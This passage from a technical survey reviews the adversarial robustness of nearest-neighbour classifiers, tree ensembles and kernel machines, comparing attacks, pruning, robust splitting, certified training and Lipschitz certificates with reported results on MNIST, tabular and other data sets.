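These distances rise with k, but that may only mean the attacks get worse. On 0s and 8s, the bounds computed by Wang, Liu and colleagues place the mean minimal perturbation between 2.27 and 2.49 for k = 1 and between 2.18 and 3.79 for k = 9. These ranges overlap, so robustness could rise, fall or stay the same. In *Adversarial Examples for k-Nearest Neighbor Classifiers Based on Higher-Order Voronoi Diagrams*, Sitawarin, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2021) later searched outward from x through neighbouring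 regions. For k between 3 and 7, they found mean distances up to 25% smaller than those found by the next best attack, so weak attacks explain at least part of the apparent gain on some data.

### Uncertain labels and the choice of k

In *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017) study theoretically how k affects robustness when the training set is very large. They consider two classes and compare k-NN with the Bayes-optimal rule, which always predicts the more probable label and so has the highest possible clean accuracy.

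Their first theorem keeps k fixed while the training set grows. If the data are spread continuously around an input x, and the probability of each label varies continuously there and is strictly between 0 and 1, the minimal perturbation at x converges to zero. To prove this, they place many small, separate balls near x. With enough data, each ball contains at least k training points. With enough balls, the k nearest neighbours of one ball's centre all carry one label, and those of another centre all carry the other. So whichever label the classifier gives x, it gives a nearby point the opposite label.

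Suppose every input has label 1 with probability 0.9. The Bayes-optimal rule always predicts 1, so no perturbation can change its prediction. The clean accuracy of 1-NN approaches 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%, but one stored point in ten has label 0, and in a large training set one of these is very close to any input. With k = 5, at least three of the five neighbours must have label 0. The probability of this at a given location is about 0.9%, but with a large enough training set there is such a location near every input. Robust accuracy therefore approaches zero at any nonzero perturbation budget. This vulnerability comes from the nearest-neighbour rule, since the Bayes-optimal rule is more accurate and fully robust on the same data.

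The second theorem applies when k grows at least as fast as √(dn log n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of training points. The share of each label among the k neighbours is then close to its expected value at all points at once, so no small region has the wrong majority. As n grows, k-NN becomes as robust as the Bayes-optimal rule. For MNIST, with d = 784 and n = 60,000, √(dn log n) is about 22,700 before any constant factor, nearly four times the number of training examples of a typical digit. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri consider such values too high for practical use and leave open whether a smaller k would be enough.

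### Pruning the training set

If stray labels make 1-NN fragile, removing some training points should help. In adversarial pruning, Yang and colleagues choose a radius r and keep the largest subset of the training data in which points with different labels are at least 2r apart. Every remaining point is then at least r from the decision boundary. By the triangle inequality, an input at distance s from a remaining point of its own class is classified correctly under any perturbation smaller than r − s, so the guarantee weakens as s grows and disappears at s = r.

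To find the subset, they connect every pair of differently labelled points that are too close, then delete the fewest points needed to remove every connection. With two classes, a standard matching algorithm solves this exactly. With three or more, the problem is NP-hard, but a greedy method deletes at most twice as many points as necessary.

An earlier pruning method by Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri always keeps points whose labels clearly agree with those of their neighbours, and its robustness approaches that of the Bayes-optimal rule. Yang and colleagues object that the Bayes-optimal rule maximises clean accuracy and may itself be fragile. They aim instead for the classifier with the highest robust accuracy at budget r, which they call r-optimal. They did not prove convergence to this classifier, but *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (2020) later did.

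In experiments by Yang and colleagues, pruning consistently made k-NN and tree-based classifiers more robust, and on several data sets it did better than adversarial training. The earlier method beat plain 1-NN on two data sets with few features. On handwritten 1s and 7s, it was slightly less accurate than 1-NN at small perturbation budgets and more accurate at large ones. That test used two white-box attacks. The first moved each input along the line to the nearest point of the other class, and the second attacked a smooth substitute for 1-NN. Neither finds the shortest perturbation, so the reported accuracies are probably too high.

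### Data on a low-dimensional surface

The first theorem on k does not cover data whose labels are certain, as is roughly true of handwritten digits. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) argue that 1-NN can be robust on such data, assuming that each class lies on a surface with far fewer dimensions than the input space. Like Tanay and Griffin, they attribute adversarial examples to directions in which the data do not vary, and they add that more of these directions give an attacker more room.

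Suppose two classes lie on separate surfaces 2ρ apart, and every point on each surface is within distance g of a training point of its class. If an attacker moves an input off its surface by up to ε, it is still at most ε + g from a training point of its own class and at least 2ρ − ε from the other surface. 1-NN therefore labels it correctly whenever g < 2(ρ − ε). Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compare this with an idealised form of adversarial training that guarantees the right label only within ρ of each training point. That guarantee covers the attacked input only if g ≤ ρ − ε, so the training points must be twice as dense in each direction as for 1-NN. For two parallel flat surfaces of dimension m, this form of adversarial training needs at least 2^(m/2) times as many points as 1-NN, which is 32 times as many when m = 10.

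They tested this on two parallel planes in spaces of increasing dimension. An adversarially trained network with 6,498 training points was less robust than a nearest-neighbour classifier with 450. However, the training points formed a regular grid, and if the grids on the two planes were aligned, the 1-NN boundary would be exactly halfway between the planes. Real data are rarely so favourable to 1-NN. The theorem also covers only what adversarial training guarantees, and a real network may well classify points correctly outside the balls it was trained on.

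### The comparison on MNIST

On MNIST, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compared nearest neighbours with Madry's adversarially trained network, which was trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. At ε = 0.5, an iterative gradient attack reduced the network's accuracy to 0%, while nearest neighbours had 78% accuracy on the same images. But the attack used the network's gradients to compute those images, so they were white-box examples for the network and only transferred examples for nearest neighbours.

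A second attack targeted the nearest-neighbour classifier directly. It repeatedly found the training points closest to the image and moved the image away from those of the true class and towards the others. The resulting images fooled the nearest-neighbour classifier but not the network. Each model resisted the examples made to fool the other, so neither result shows which is more robust.

The 78% cannot be a robust accuracy. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so a budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey. A classifier gives that grey image one label, so its true robust accuracy at this budget is at most the share of the most common digit, about 11%. The exact attack had already reduced 1-NN's accuracy to 73% at the smaller budget of ε = 0.1.

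With a large perturbation budget, an attack may change the image's true label too. Some of the adversarial images made against nearest-neighbour classifiers began to look like the target digit, and the network still labelled one that looked like an 8 as a 0 with 91% confidence. *Measuring Adversarial Robustness using a Voronoi-Epsilon Adversary* proposes to avoid this by confining the attacker to the Voronoi cell of the original training point as well as to the budget. 1-NN is then the most robust classifier on the training data, but this follows directly from the restriction, because 1-NN assigns the same label throughout a cell.

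### Neighbours in learned features

Pixel distance is a poor guide to what a photograph shows, so several defences search for neighbours among a network's internal features instead. Deep k-NN, by Nicolas Papernot and Patrick McDaniel, does this at every layer and adds up the votes. A simpler version uses only the last hidden layer. Sitawarin and Wagner attacked both on MNIST, first with an earlier gradient attack of their own and then with the improved one described above:

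| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Mean ℓ2, earlier attack | Mean ℓ2, improved attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-NN on pixels, k = 5 | 96.7% | 3.32 | 2.19 |
| Last layer, ordinary network | 99.1% | 2.10 | 1.52 |
| Last layer, adversarially trained network | 98.7% | 2.93 | 2.30 |
| All layers, ordinary network | 98.8% | 1.99 | 1.75 |
| All layers, adversarially trained network | 97.7% | 2.68 | 2.46 |

Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, the mean distance without neighbour search was 1.40 for the ordinary network and 2.83 for the adversarially trained one. k-NN on pixels and the last-layer version of the adversarially trained network both seemed more robust than adversarial training alone under the earlier attack, but neither did under the improved one. All these distances are upper bounds from different attacks, so small differences between them mean little.

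Adversarial training of the features increased the mean distance by 0.7 to 0.8 in both designs. Adding a neighbour search increased it by at most 0.35 for an ordinary network and not at all for an adversarially trained one. In these hybrids, robustness seems to depend more on how the network was trained than on the final vote. A third design, which Abhimanyu Dubey and colleagues built for large photographs, had a mean distance of only 1.26 with an ordinary network. Sitawarin and Wagner caution that they tested it only on MNIST, so it may do better on the images it was built for.

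Deep k-NN also gives each prediction a credibility score based on how many neighbours agree with it. Images with the smallest adversarial perturbations received very low scores. Fooling the classifier while achieving the maximum score required a mean distance of 4.03, and changes of that size were clearly visible and resembled the target digit. The score may therefore help to detect attacks on MNIST, although Sitawarin and Wagner note that a better attack could prove this wrong.

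## Decision trees and tree ensembles

A decision tree classifies an input by comparing one feature at a time with a threshold, such as checking whether a certain pixel is above 0.5. The results lead to a leaf, which holds a number. A tree ensemble adds up the numbers from many trees and, with two classes, takes the label from the sign of the sum. Random forests train their trees separately on random samples of the data. Boosting trains them one after another, with each new tree correcting errors of the earlier ones. Boosted trees are popular for tabular data, where each feature is a separate measurement such as an age or a byte count.

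### A score without a gradient

Each leaf of a tree covers a box in the input space, bounded by the thresholds on the path to it. An ensemble's summed score is constant wherever the same boxes overlap and changes only at thresholds, so projected gradient descent (PGD) has no gradient to follow.

Suppose three stumps, which are trees with a single split, each test a different feature and vote positive if it is above 0.5, with the majority deciding the label. On the input (0.49, 0.52, 0.90) they vote negative, positive and positive, so the label is positive. Lowering the second feature by 0.02 to 0.50 flips the second vote and makes the label negative. The minimal perturbation is therefore 0.02 in ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1, yet the gradient at the input is zero, and so is any finite-difference estimate of it with a step of 0.01 or less.

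A tree's score is constant between thresholds, so its gradient doesn't show an attacker which way the nearest boundary lies. As in other cases of gradient masking, this doesn't move the boundary farther away, and an attacker with full access to the model can still find it by reading the thresholds directly.

### Why the exact attack is hard

The thresholds of one tree are easy to read, but many trees together can encode a hard logical problem. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016) proved this in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* using 3-SAT, which is NP-complete. An instance of 3-SAT is a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies all of them.

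The proof turns each variable into a feature that counts as true above 0.5, and each clause into a tree that tests its three variables. Exactly one path through each tree makes its clause false. With m clauses, the leaf at the end of that path has the value −m and every other leaf has the value 1. An input's score is the sum of the leaves it reaches, so it is m if the input satisfies every clause and at most −m + (m − 1) = −1 if it violates any. An input with a positive score therefore exists only if some assignment of true and false values satisfies every clause.

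An attacker who starts from a negative input has to find a positive one, so the problem is hard under any norm. But this is a worst-case result about trees constructed for the proof, and ensembles from ordinary training may be easier to attack.

### The mixed-integer program

Kantchelian and colleagues compute exact minimal perturbations by writing the ensemble as a mixed-integer program. A yes-or-no variable for each threshold records which side of it the changed input falls on, and another variable for each leaf records whether the input reaches it. Constraints keep these variables consistent. For example, a feature below 0.3 must also be below 0.5, and each tree must reach exactly one leaf, which must agree with the thresholds on its path. A final constraint requires the sum of the leaf values to have the wrong sign.

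The distance also fits into the program, because the score does not change between two neighbouring thresholds on a feature. To reach a given interval, the attacker needs to move the feature only to the interval's nearest edge, so each feature has a short list of possible costs. For the three stumps, let pₖ be 1 if feature k ends at or below 0.5, and 0 otherwise. The ℓ1 attack then minimises

0.01(1 − p₁) + 0.02p₂ + 0.40p₃, subject to p₁ + p₂ + p₃ ≥ 2.

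The solution is p = (1, 1, 0), with an objective value of 0.02. The program squares each feature's change for ℓ2, counts the changed features for ℓ0, and minimises the largest change for ℓ∞.

### The comparison on handwritten digits

Kantchelian and colleagues trained seven models to tell handwritten 2s from 6s. A boosted ensemble of 1,000 trees had a test error of 0.25%, as did an RBF support vector machine, which scores an input by its similarity to stored training points, and a neural network with three hidden layers. A random forest of 80 trees had an error of 0.20%, and two logistic regressions had errors of 1.5%. The researchers then attacked 100 test digits that every model classified correctly. Under all four norms used to measure perturbation size, the two tree ensembles were fooled by the smallest perturbations. The RBF machine appeared hardest to fool.

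The distances are exact for the trees and the logistic regressions, so the trees were certainly more brittle than a linear model on these digits, despite their lower error. The distances for the neural network and the RBF machine are only upper bounds, found by gradient and coordinate searches.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, retrained the boosted model with the same number and depth of trees. Its average minimal perturbation under the exact attack was 0.064 in ℓ∞, or about 16 grey levels out of 255. For the same pair of digits, Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020), in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, report an exact ℓ2 average of 0.183, equivalent to changing a single pixel by about 47 grey levels. With all ten digits, the averages for their boosted model were 0.014 in ℓ∞ and 0.043 in ℓ2. The exact ℓ2 average for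 1-NN on MNIST was 1.49, about 35 times the boosted model's ten-digit average.

Threshold positions explain much of this brittleness. More than 80% of MNIST pixels are completely black or completely white. If no training pixel falls between 0.01 and 0.5, thresholds at either value separate the training data equally well, and ordinary training does not favor the one at 0.5. In *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019) plotted the thresholds of an ordinary boosted model for 2s and 6s and found them very close to 0 or 1. A barely visible change can then push a black pixel across a threshold near 0.

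Kantchelian and colleagues' result shows that linearity isn't necessary for vulnerability, since boosted trees are extremely non-linear and still easier to fool than neural networks. They present this as evidence against the linearity hypothesis, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued mainly that linearity is sufficient, which the result doesn't contradict. Tree ensembles also share one property with linear models. A sum of stumps is a sum of separate functions of each feature, so an ℓ∞ attacker can again add up small effects from many pixels, although these functions change in jumps rather than linearly.

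### A faster search over leaves

The exact attack took more than six minutes per image on the ten-digit model and 52 minutes per input on a model trained on 10.5 million records from particle physics. Zhang and colleagues replace it with a search over leaf tuples, which are lists of one leaf from each tree. A tuple is possible only if the boxes of its leaves all overlap. The score is constant within the overlap, and the point closest to the original input is easy to compute one feature at a time.

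The search begins with an input that the model already misclassifies, usually far from the original. At each step, it considers replacing the leaf of one tree at a time and chooses the replacement that brings the input closest to the original while keeping the wrong label. It stops when no single replacement brings the input closer. The search only needs to check trees whose leaf boundaries prevent the current input from moving closer to the original, because changing any other tree's leaf cannot reduce the distance. On an MNIST model with 400 trees, this restriction left about 368 candidates per step.

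Attacks that see only labels do worse than attacks that replace leaves because they follow the decision boundary in small steps. The boundary of a tree ensemble has many right-angled corners, and a small-step attack may have to move away from the original input first to get around one, whereas replacing a leaf jumps past it.

Zhang and colleagues compared these attacks on ordinary boosted trees for the ten MNIST digits and on trees trained with the robust splitting method described below. SignOPT and HopSkipJump see only labels, while Cube changes a few random features at a time and keeps changes that lower the score of the correct class. The table gives average ℓ∞ distances:

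| Attack | Ordinary trees | Robust trees | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SignOPT | 0.195 | 0.513 | 2.6 times |
| HopSkipJump | 0.117 | 0.389 | 3.3 times |
| Cube | 0.056 | 0.296 | 5.3 times |
| Leaf-tuple search | 0.029 | 0.290 | 10 times |
| Exact program | 0.014 | 0.270 | 19 times |

The leaf-tuple search took about a quarter of a second per image. The average distance it found for ordinary trees was still twice the exact average, although the exact averages come from fewer images. The weaker attacks overestimated the robustness of ordinary trees far more than that of robust trees, which hid most of the benefit of robust training. On the particle physics model, the leaf-tuple search matched the exact average to three decimal places.

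### Robustness on tabular data

The choice of attack matters just as much for security data. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) attacked random forests and XGBoost, a widely used boosting program, on one phishing dataset and three network traffic datasets. Their robustness index is the average accuracy over ℓ∞ budgets from 0 to 0.3, with every feature scaled to a standard deviation of 1.

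On the phishing data, XGBoost had a clean accuracy of 98.1%. Its robustness index was 0.98 under ZOO, which estimates gradients from finite differences, so that attack had almost no effect. The index was 0.36 under Square Attack, the random search in AutoAttack, and 0.65 under HopSkipJump. Running ZOO for ten times as many steps or estimating the gradient from more features did not lower the index on this data, as one would expect if most of the estimated differences were zero.

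These results come from single runs on 300 test records, and on only 120 for HopSkipJump. Rajhans and Khawarev repeated the main comparison with five random seeds, and the gap between ZOO and Square Attack averaged 0.575 with a standard deviation of 0.029. So the gap is unlikely to be chance, even if the individual values are imprecise. Similar gaps appeared on the three traffic data sets.

The results do not show that either kind of ensemble is consistently more robust. Under Square Attack, the random forest's index was 0.79 on the phishing data, far above XGBoost's, but on the traffic data set UNSW-NB15 it was 0.18, compared with 0.30 for XGBoost. ZOO was somewhat more effective against forests, which Rajhans and Khawarev attribute to smoother boundaries. But a forest's score is piecewise constant, like XGBoost's. The forests' trees were up to twice as deep in these experiments, so a finite-difference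 step may have crossed more thresholds.

These results also don't show whether trees are more fragile than neural networks. A small network had an index of 0.61 on the phishing data under a single gradient step, but Rajhans and Khawarev never ran Square Attack on it. Ten-step PGD gave the network a higher index, 0.73, which is a sign of a badly tuned attack, and they traced the problem to a step size that was too small.

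It is also unclear what a small perturbation means for such data. Rajhans and Khawarev describe the phishing features as taking two or three values, and their attacks may produce values that no real page could have. After scaling, the two values of a yes-or-no feature are at least 2 apart, so a perturbation of at most 0.3 cannot reach a threshold halfway between them. The successful attacks must therefore exploit thresholds close to an actual value, as on the digits, or features with finer values. Moving a threshold that is close to an actual value to the middle of the gap between values would remove that weakness without changing any training predictions.

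### Adversarial boosting

Kantchelian and colleagues tried to remove such weaknesses with adversarial boosting, a form of adversarial training. Before adding each tree, they attacked all 11,876 training digits and added the altered digits, with their correct labels, to the training set. The attack changed up to 28 pixels per digit by any amount, choosing the most damaging pixel at each step. To find that pixel quickly, the algorithm passes through each tree once and skips branches that would require changing more than one pixel. In 1,000 rounds, the attack generated more than 11 million adversarial examples.

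The hardened model needed trees six levels deep instead of four and had a slightly lower test error of 0.20%. In ℓ0 it appeared more robust than the RBF machine, though the solver could not finish and gave only upper bounds. In ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ it was easier to fool than the ordinary boosted model.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the early trees are the cause. Boosting never revises a tree, so trees from the first rounds stay in the ensemble without having learned from later adversarial examples. But this does not explain why robustness rose in ℓ0 and fell in the other norms. The main cause seems more likely to be a mismatch between the training and testing norms. When Andriushchenko and Hein trained on ℓ∞ examples instead, the robust accuracy of boosted trees on the same digits rose from 10.4% to 84.9% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, while clean accuracy fell from 99.6% to 97.7%.

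Retraining with adversarial examples does not always help on tabular data. Rajhans and Khawarev raised XGBoost's index on the phishing data from 0.37 to 0.76 by retraining with Square Attack examples, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. The same procedure lowered the random forest's index from 0.77 to 0.72.

### Robust splitting

Chen and colleagues change how training chooses each split. An ordinary algorithm tries every feature and threshold and takes the split that best separates the labels, ignoring how close the points lie to the threshold. In one of their examples, which has ten points, the best ordinary split classifies eight correctly, but all ten are so close to the threshold that an attacker can make every prediction wrong. A split on the other feature classifies only seven correctly, but no perturbation within the budget changes that.

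Robust splitting gives each split the worst score that an attacker could cause. Only points within ε of the threshold can change sides, but n such points have 2ⁿ possible arrangements. For boosted trees, Chen and colleagues check only four: the nearby points all stay where they are, all move left, all move right, or all swap sides. The algorithm takes the lowest of the four scores for each split, then chooses the split whose lowest score is highest.

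On 2s and 6s, robust splitting raised the exact average ℓ∞ distance from 0.064 to 0.315 and reduced clean accuracy by only 0.1 points, again with deeper trees. On cod-rna, a genetic dataset with eight features, the distance rose only from 0.034 to 0.054, and clean accuracy fell from 96.5% to 88.0%. Shallower trees alone did not give a comparable gain on MNIST, so robust splitting does more than simplify the model.

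### Certified stumps and trees

For stumps, Andriushchenko and Hein found an exact ℓ∞ certificate that needs no mixed-integer program. Each stump uses one feature, and an ℓ∞ attacker can change every feature independently, so the algorithm can handle each feature separately. It groups the stumps by feature, finds the lowest total output each group can reach within the budget, and adds up these totals. For T stumps, this takes time proportional to T log T per input.

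In the earlier example, each positive vote counts as +1 and each negative vote as −1. At ε = 0.01, none of the positive votes can change, so the lowest possible total is −1 + 1 + 1 = 1 and the label is safe. At ε = 0.02, the second vote can change, which lowers that total to −1, and the attack succeeds.

With deeper trees, the worst cases of two trees may require moving the same feature in opposite directions, so the sum of each tree's worst case is only a lower bound on the ensemble's score under attack. A positive bound proves that a positively labelled input is robust, but a negative bound is inconclusive. Andriushchenko and Hein train the ensemble to improve this bound, and they prune each new tree so that it cannot worsen the bound on the training loss. With n training points, their method takes time proportional to n² in the worst case, compared with n log n for XGBoost.

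They compared ordinary boosted trees, robust splitting and their own certified training on two-class tasks. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then robust accuracy, which they computed with a mixed-integer program:

| Data | ℓ∞ budget | Ordinary trees | Robust splitting | Certified training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.3 | 99.3% / 19.0% | 99.3% / 86.9% | 99.3% / 93.4% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 77.3% / 44.8% | 77.9% / 59.7% | 72.7% / 64.3% |
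| cod-rna | 0.025 | 96.6% / 62.4% | 89.8% / 75.8% | 93.1% / 78.7% |
| Digits 2 and 6 | 0.3 | 99.6% / 10.4% | 99.5% / 93.1% | 99.3% / 96.2% |
| Sandals and sneakers | 0.1 | 98.3% / 0.2% | 96.9% / 86.8% | 96.4% / 92.0% |

Most of the fragility on breast cancer and digits therefore comes from how the trees are trained. Far more robust trees with almost the same accuracy exist, but greedy splitting misses them because its score ignores how far points lie from the threshold. On the digits, certified training places nearly all thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7, where perturbations within this budget cannot push a black or white pixel across them.

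Certified training reduced clean accuracy more on diabetes and cod-rna, by 4.6 and 3.5 points, and improved robustness less, probably because there are fewer empty gaps between their feature values. If training points lie near every useful threshold, a robust tree has to give up on some of those points or use a less informative feature.

Andriushchenko and Hein report that boosted trees with certified training reach a clean accuracy of 97.3% and a certified accuracy of 87.5% on all ten MNIST digits with a perturbation budget of 0.3. 1-NN was much harder to fool than ordinary boosted trees, but its robust accuracy was only 72.9% at a smaller budget of 0.1, so certified training makes boosted trees the more robust of the two.

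Trees that compare single pixels with thresholds are poorly suited to photographs even without an attacker, and training does not remove this limit. On CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255, the certified trees had a clean accuracy of 41.5% and a robust accuracy of 25.3%, compared with 49.5% and at least 32.0% for the best certified convolutional network in the same comparison.

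## Kernel machines and Gaussian processes

A kernel machine compares an input with stored training points, as a nearest-neighbour classifier does, but every training point contributes to the answer. A function K(x, z), called the kernel, measures how similar two inputs are, and the score is a weighted sum of similarities:

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ).

Here the xᵢ are the training points and training chooses the weights αᵢ. With two classes the sign of the score gives the label. With more, the machine computes one score per class and picks the highest. Two common kernels are

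- Gaussian (also called RBF): K(x, z) = exp(−‖x − z‖² / 2σ²)
- Laplacian: K(x, z) = exp(−‖x − z‖ / σ)

Both kernels equal 1 when the two inputs are identical and fall towards 0 as the inputs move apart, at a rate set by the length scale σ. Kernel ridge regression fits its weights with squared error, kernel logistic regression with the cross-entropy loss, and an SVM with the hinge loss, which is zero for points on the correct side of the decision boundary by a wide enough margin.

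The RBF machine in Kantchelian and colleagues' comparison was of this kind, and only upper bounds supported its apparent lead. For kernel machines, however, the kernel's smoothness also gives a lower bound.

### A certificate from the length scale

A kernel implicitly maps each input x to a vector φ(x), often with infinitely many coordinates, so that K(x, z) is the inner product of φ(x) and φ(z). The score is linear in φ(x), with weight vector Σᵢ αᵢφ(xᵢ). The length of this weight vector, written ‖f‖, follows from the kernel alone:

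‖f‖² = Σᵢⱼ αᵢαⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ).

As in any linear model, the score cannot change by more than the length of the weights times the length of the change:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖ · ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖.

Fiedler (2023), in *Lipschitz and Hölder continuity in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, proves this inequality, which he describes as folklore. For a Gaussian kernel and two inputs at an ℓ2 distance of r,

‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖² = 2 − 2 exp(−r² / 2σ²) ≤ r² / σ²,

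because 1 − e⁻ᵗ is never more than t. A perturbation of length r therefore changes the score by at most ‖f‖r/σ. To flip the sign, it has to change the score by at least |f(x)|, so no ℓ2 perturbation smaller than

σ · |f(x)| / ‖f‖

can do so. With σ = 2, a score of 1 and ‖f‖ = 10, the certified distance is 0.2.

This certificate guarantees little robustness to ℓ∞ attacks on images. Changing each of a digit's 784 pixels by ε produces a perturbation of ℓ2 length 28ε, so a certified distance of 0.2 covers ℓ∞ perturbations of only up to about 0.007, less than two grey levels out of 255. The certified distance also never exceeds σ, because |f(x)| is at most ‖f‖.

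For the Laplacian kernel, the squared distance between φ(x) and φ(x′) is 2 − 2 exp(−r/σ), which is at most 2r/σ. The score can change by up to ‖f‖√(2r/σ), so the certified distance is only (σ/2)(|f(x)|/‖f‖)². With the same numbers as before, this distance is 0.01, twenty times smaller than the previous one. Because of the square root, making the perturbation a hundred times smaller reduces the bound on the score change only tenfold. Fiedler points out that, in general, a kernel can change at a limited rate even if some functions built from it do not. A Laplacian machine with finitely many training points does have a limited slope, at most Σ|αᵢ|/σ, but this sum may be very large when there are tens of thousands of points. The weaker certificate doesn't show that Laplacian machines are easier to fool.

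A tighter guarantee comes from considering only inputs near the original. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, bound how fast the predicted class's lead over another class can change within a distance R of the input. If the lead is m and its slope there is at most L, no perturbation smaller than both m/L and R can change the label to that other class. They choose the R that gives the best guarantee. For a Gaussian kernel, they bound L by a sum over pairs of training points, taking the worst case for each pair separately. No single perturbation can produce all these worst cases at once, so they call the result not very tight.

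Software can also check individual inputs. *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines* (Ranzato and Zanella, 2019) describes SAVer, which tracks the range of values that each step of the computation could take under any allowed perturbation. If every possible result gives the same label, SAVer certifies the input as robust.

### The case for kernel machines

*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest case that kernel machines are more robust than neural networks. It compares Gaussian and Laplacian machines, trained with all three losses, to fully connected networks and two convolutional networks, the small LeNet and the much larger WideResNet. Most of the results come from Fashion-MNIST, KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) and QMNIST (digits), with smaller tests on CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and three tabular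 data sets.

For the kernel machines, they searched over length scales and either regularisation strengths or learning rates. For the fully connected networks, they searched over width, depth, learning rate and weight decay. In each case they kept the model with the best clean validation accuracy, so they did not choose any model for its robustness. They attacked with 100 steps of PGD and with the cross-entropy version of PGD from AutoAttack, and reported the lower of the two accuracies.

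The table gives clean accuracy and robust accuracy at the stated ℓ∞ budgets, in percent, for models without adversarial training:

| Model | Fashion-MNIST, clean | 8/255 | KMNIST, clean | 8/255 | 20/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | 93.6 | 0.0 | 98.6 | 95.0 | 30.7 |
| LeNet | 90.5 | 26.9 | 95.5 | 87.3 | 57.6 |
| Gaussian SVM | 89.6 | 50.7 | 93.1 | 83.0 | 49.5 |
| Laplacian SVM | 90.0 | 69.1 | 90.5 | 82.9 | 60.4 |
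| Laplacian ridge regression | 90.3 | 66.3 | 92.6 | 86.7 | 69.5 |
| Laplacian logistic regression | 88.2 | 73.0 | 92.3 | 85.1 | 62.6 |

On Fashion-MNIST, the kernel machines have a large lead in robustness, with almost the same clean accuracy as LeNet. On KMNIST, the ranking depends on the perturbation budget. Both convolutional networks beat every kernel machine in the table at 8/255, but three of the four kernel machines beat both networks at 20/255. Yadav and colleagues say that kernel machines degrade more gracefully, which fits these results better than saying they are more robust at every budget.

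Their most striking result is on KMNIST at a budget of 40/255, where Gaussian logistic regression kept an accuracy of 73.4%, compared with 28.0% for an adversarially trained LeNet and 20.1% for an adversarially trained fully connected network. The networks were trained against a budget of only 16/255, but the logistic regression had no adversarial training.

Gaussian ridge regression, which uses the same kernel, kept only 12.5%. For the Gaussian SVM, the paper gives 16.2% in its text and 3.9% in a table. If the 73.4% is right, it must be mostly due to the loss, the length scale or the way training stops, rather than the kernel. The certificate suggests one possible mechanism. Ridge regression with little regularisation fits the training labels almost exactly, which can require large weights and a large ‖f‖. Logistic regression that stops early may predict the same labels with a smaller ‖f‖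 relative to its scores. Yadav and colleagues do not report these norms, so this is a guess, but anyone with the trained models could compute them.

However, the certificate cannot confirm the 73.4%, because it cannot cover the whole budget for any image. A budget of 40/255 allows an ℓ2 change of up to 4.39 on these images, but the certified distance never exceeds the length scale σ, and the largest σ in the search for logistic regression was 4.

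Yadav and colleagues also repeated the attack with different budgets on each of 423 KMNIST images to find the smallest budget that succeeded. The median was nearly twice as large for logistic regression as for the adversarially trained networks, so logistic regression's lead doesn't come from a few unusual images. But these measurements use the same attacks, so any weakness in the attacks would affect them too.

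### Where the lead shrinks

Gaussian logistic regression's measured robustness came with lower accuracy on clean images. It labelled 87.0% of clean Fashion-MNIST images correctly, 3.6 percentage points less than LeNet. Kernel machines were more robust than fully connected networks on four of five pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, by at most about 4 points. On the same pairs, LeNet was about as robust as the kernel machines under ℓ2 attacks and more robust under ℓ∞ attacks.

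The tabular results are mixed too. Yadav and colleagues used CaFA, an attack that changes records without breaking rules inferred from the data, such as which values can occur together. At a budget of 0.03, kernel ridge regression was 85.6% accurate on bank marketing records, and a fully connected network was 80.8% accurate. On the Adult census data, kernel ridge regression was 45.4% accurate, against 61.3% for the network. On phishing data the two were about equally accurate. These accuracies cover only the altered records that still satisfied the rules.

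### Learned and random features

In an ordinary kernel machine, every pixel counts equally in the distance between two images. A recursive feature machine instead learns how much weight to give each direction in input space. It first trains a kernel machine and computes the gradient of its scores at every training point. It then averages the outer products of these gradients to form a matrix M, replaces K(x, z) with K(√M x, √M z), trains again and repeats. This stretches the input space along directions in which the scores change quickly.

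Stretching can improve accuracy but reduce robustness. If M stretches a direction by a factor of three, a perturbation in that direction moves the input three times as far in the kernel's distance, so the Gaussian certificate shrinks threefold. On SVHN with σ = 0.05, feature learning raised the clean accuracy of a Gaussian machine from 62.6% to 82.5%. The learned version was still slightly more accurate than the original at 2/255 (56.6% against 53.9%), but less accurate at 8/255 (21.3% against 34.4%). It was nevertheless the most robust model in the SVHN comparison. On Fashion-MNIST, recursive feature machines were about as robust as ordinary ridge regression.

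Random-feature classifiers approximate a kernel machine with less computation. They apply thousands of wave functions with random frequencies to the input and train a linear classifier on the results. With enough waves, inner products between these features approximate the kernel. Very wide neural networks can also approach kernel machines, with a kernel called the neural tangent kernel. In experiments by Yadav and colleagues, Gaussian random-feature classifiers became steadily more robust as the number of features grew. One with 50,000 features kept 42.9% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST at 8/255, more than LeNet but less than the kernel machines in the table.

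PGD greatly overestimated the robustness of classifiers using Laplacian random features. Yadav and colleagues also tested them with SPSA, a black-box attack that estimates the gradient from differences in the loss along random directions. On KMNIST, a classifier with 50,000 features had 71.2% accuracy at 40/255 under PGD, but only 8.1% under SPSA. Even at 1/255, accuracy was ten points lower under SPSA. The frequencies for a Laplacian kernel come from a heavy-tailed distribution, so some features oscillate extremely fast. The gradient at a point then mostly follows these oscillations instead of the slower trend towards the decision boundary. Yadav and colleagues say that the PGD figures for this classifier should not be taken at face value.

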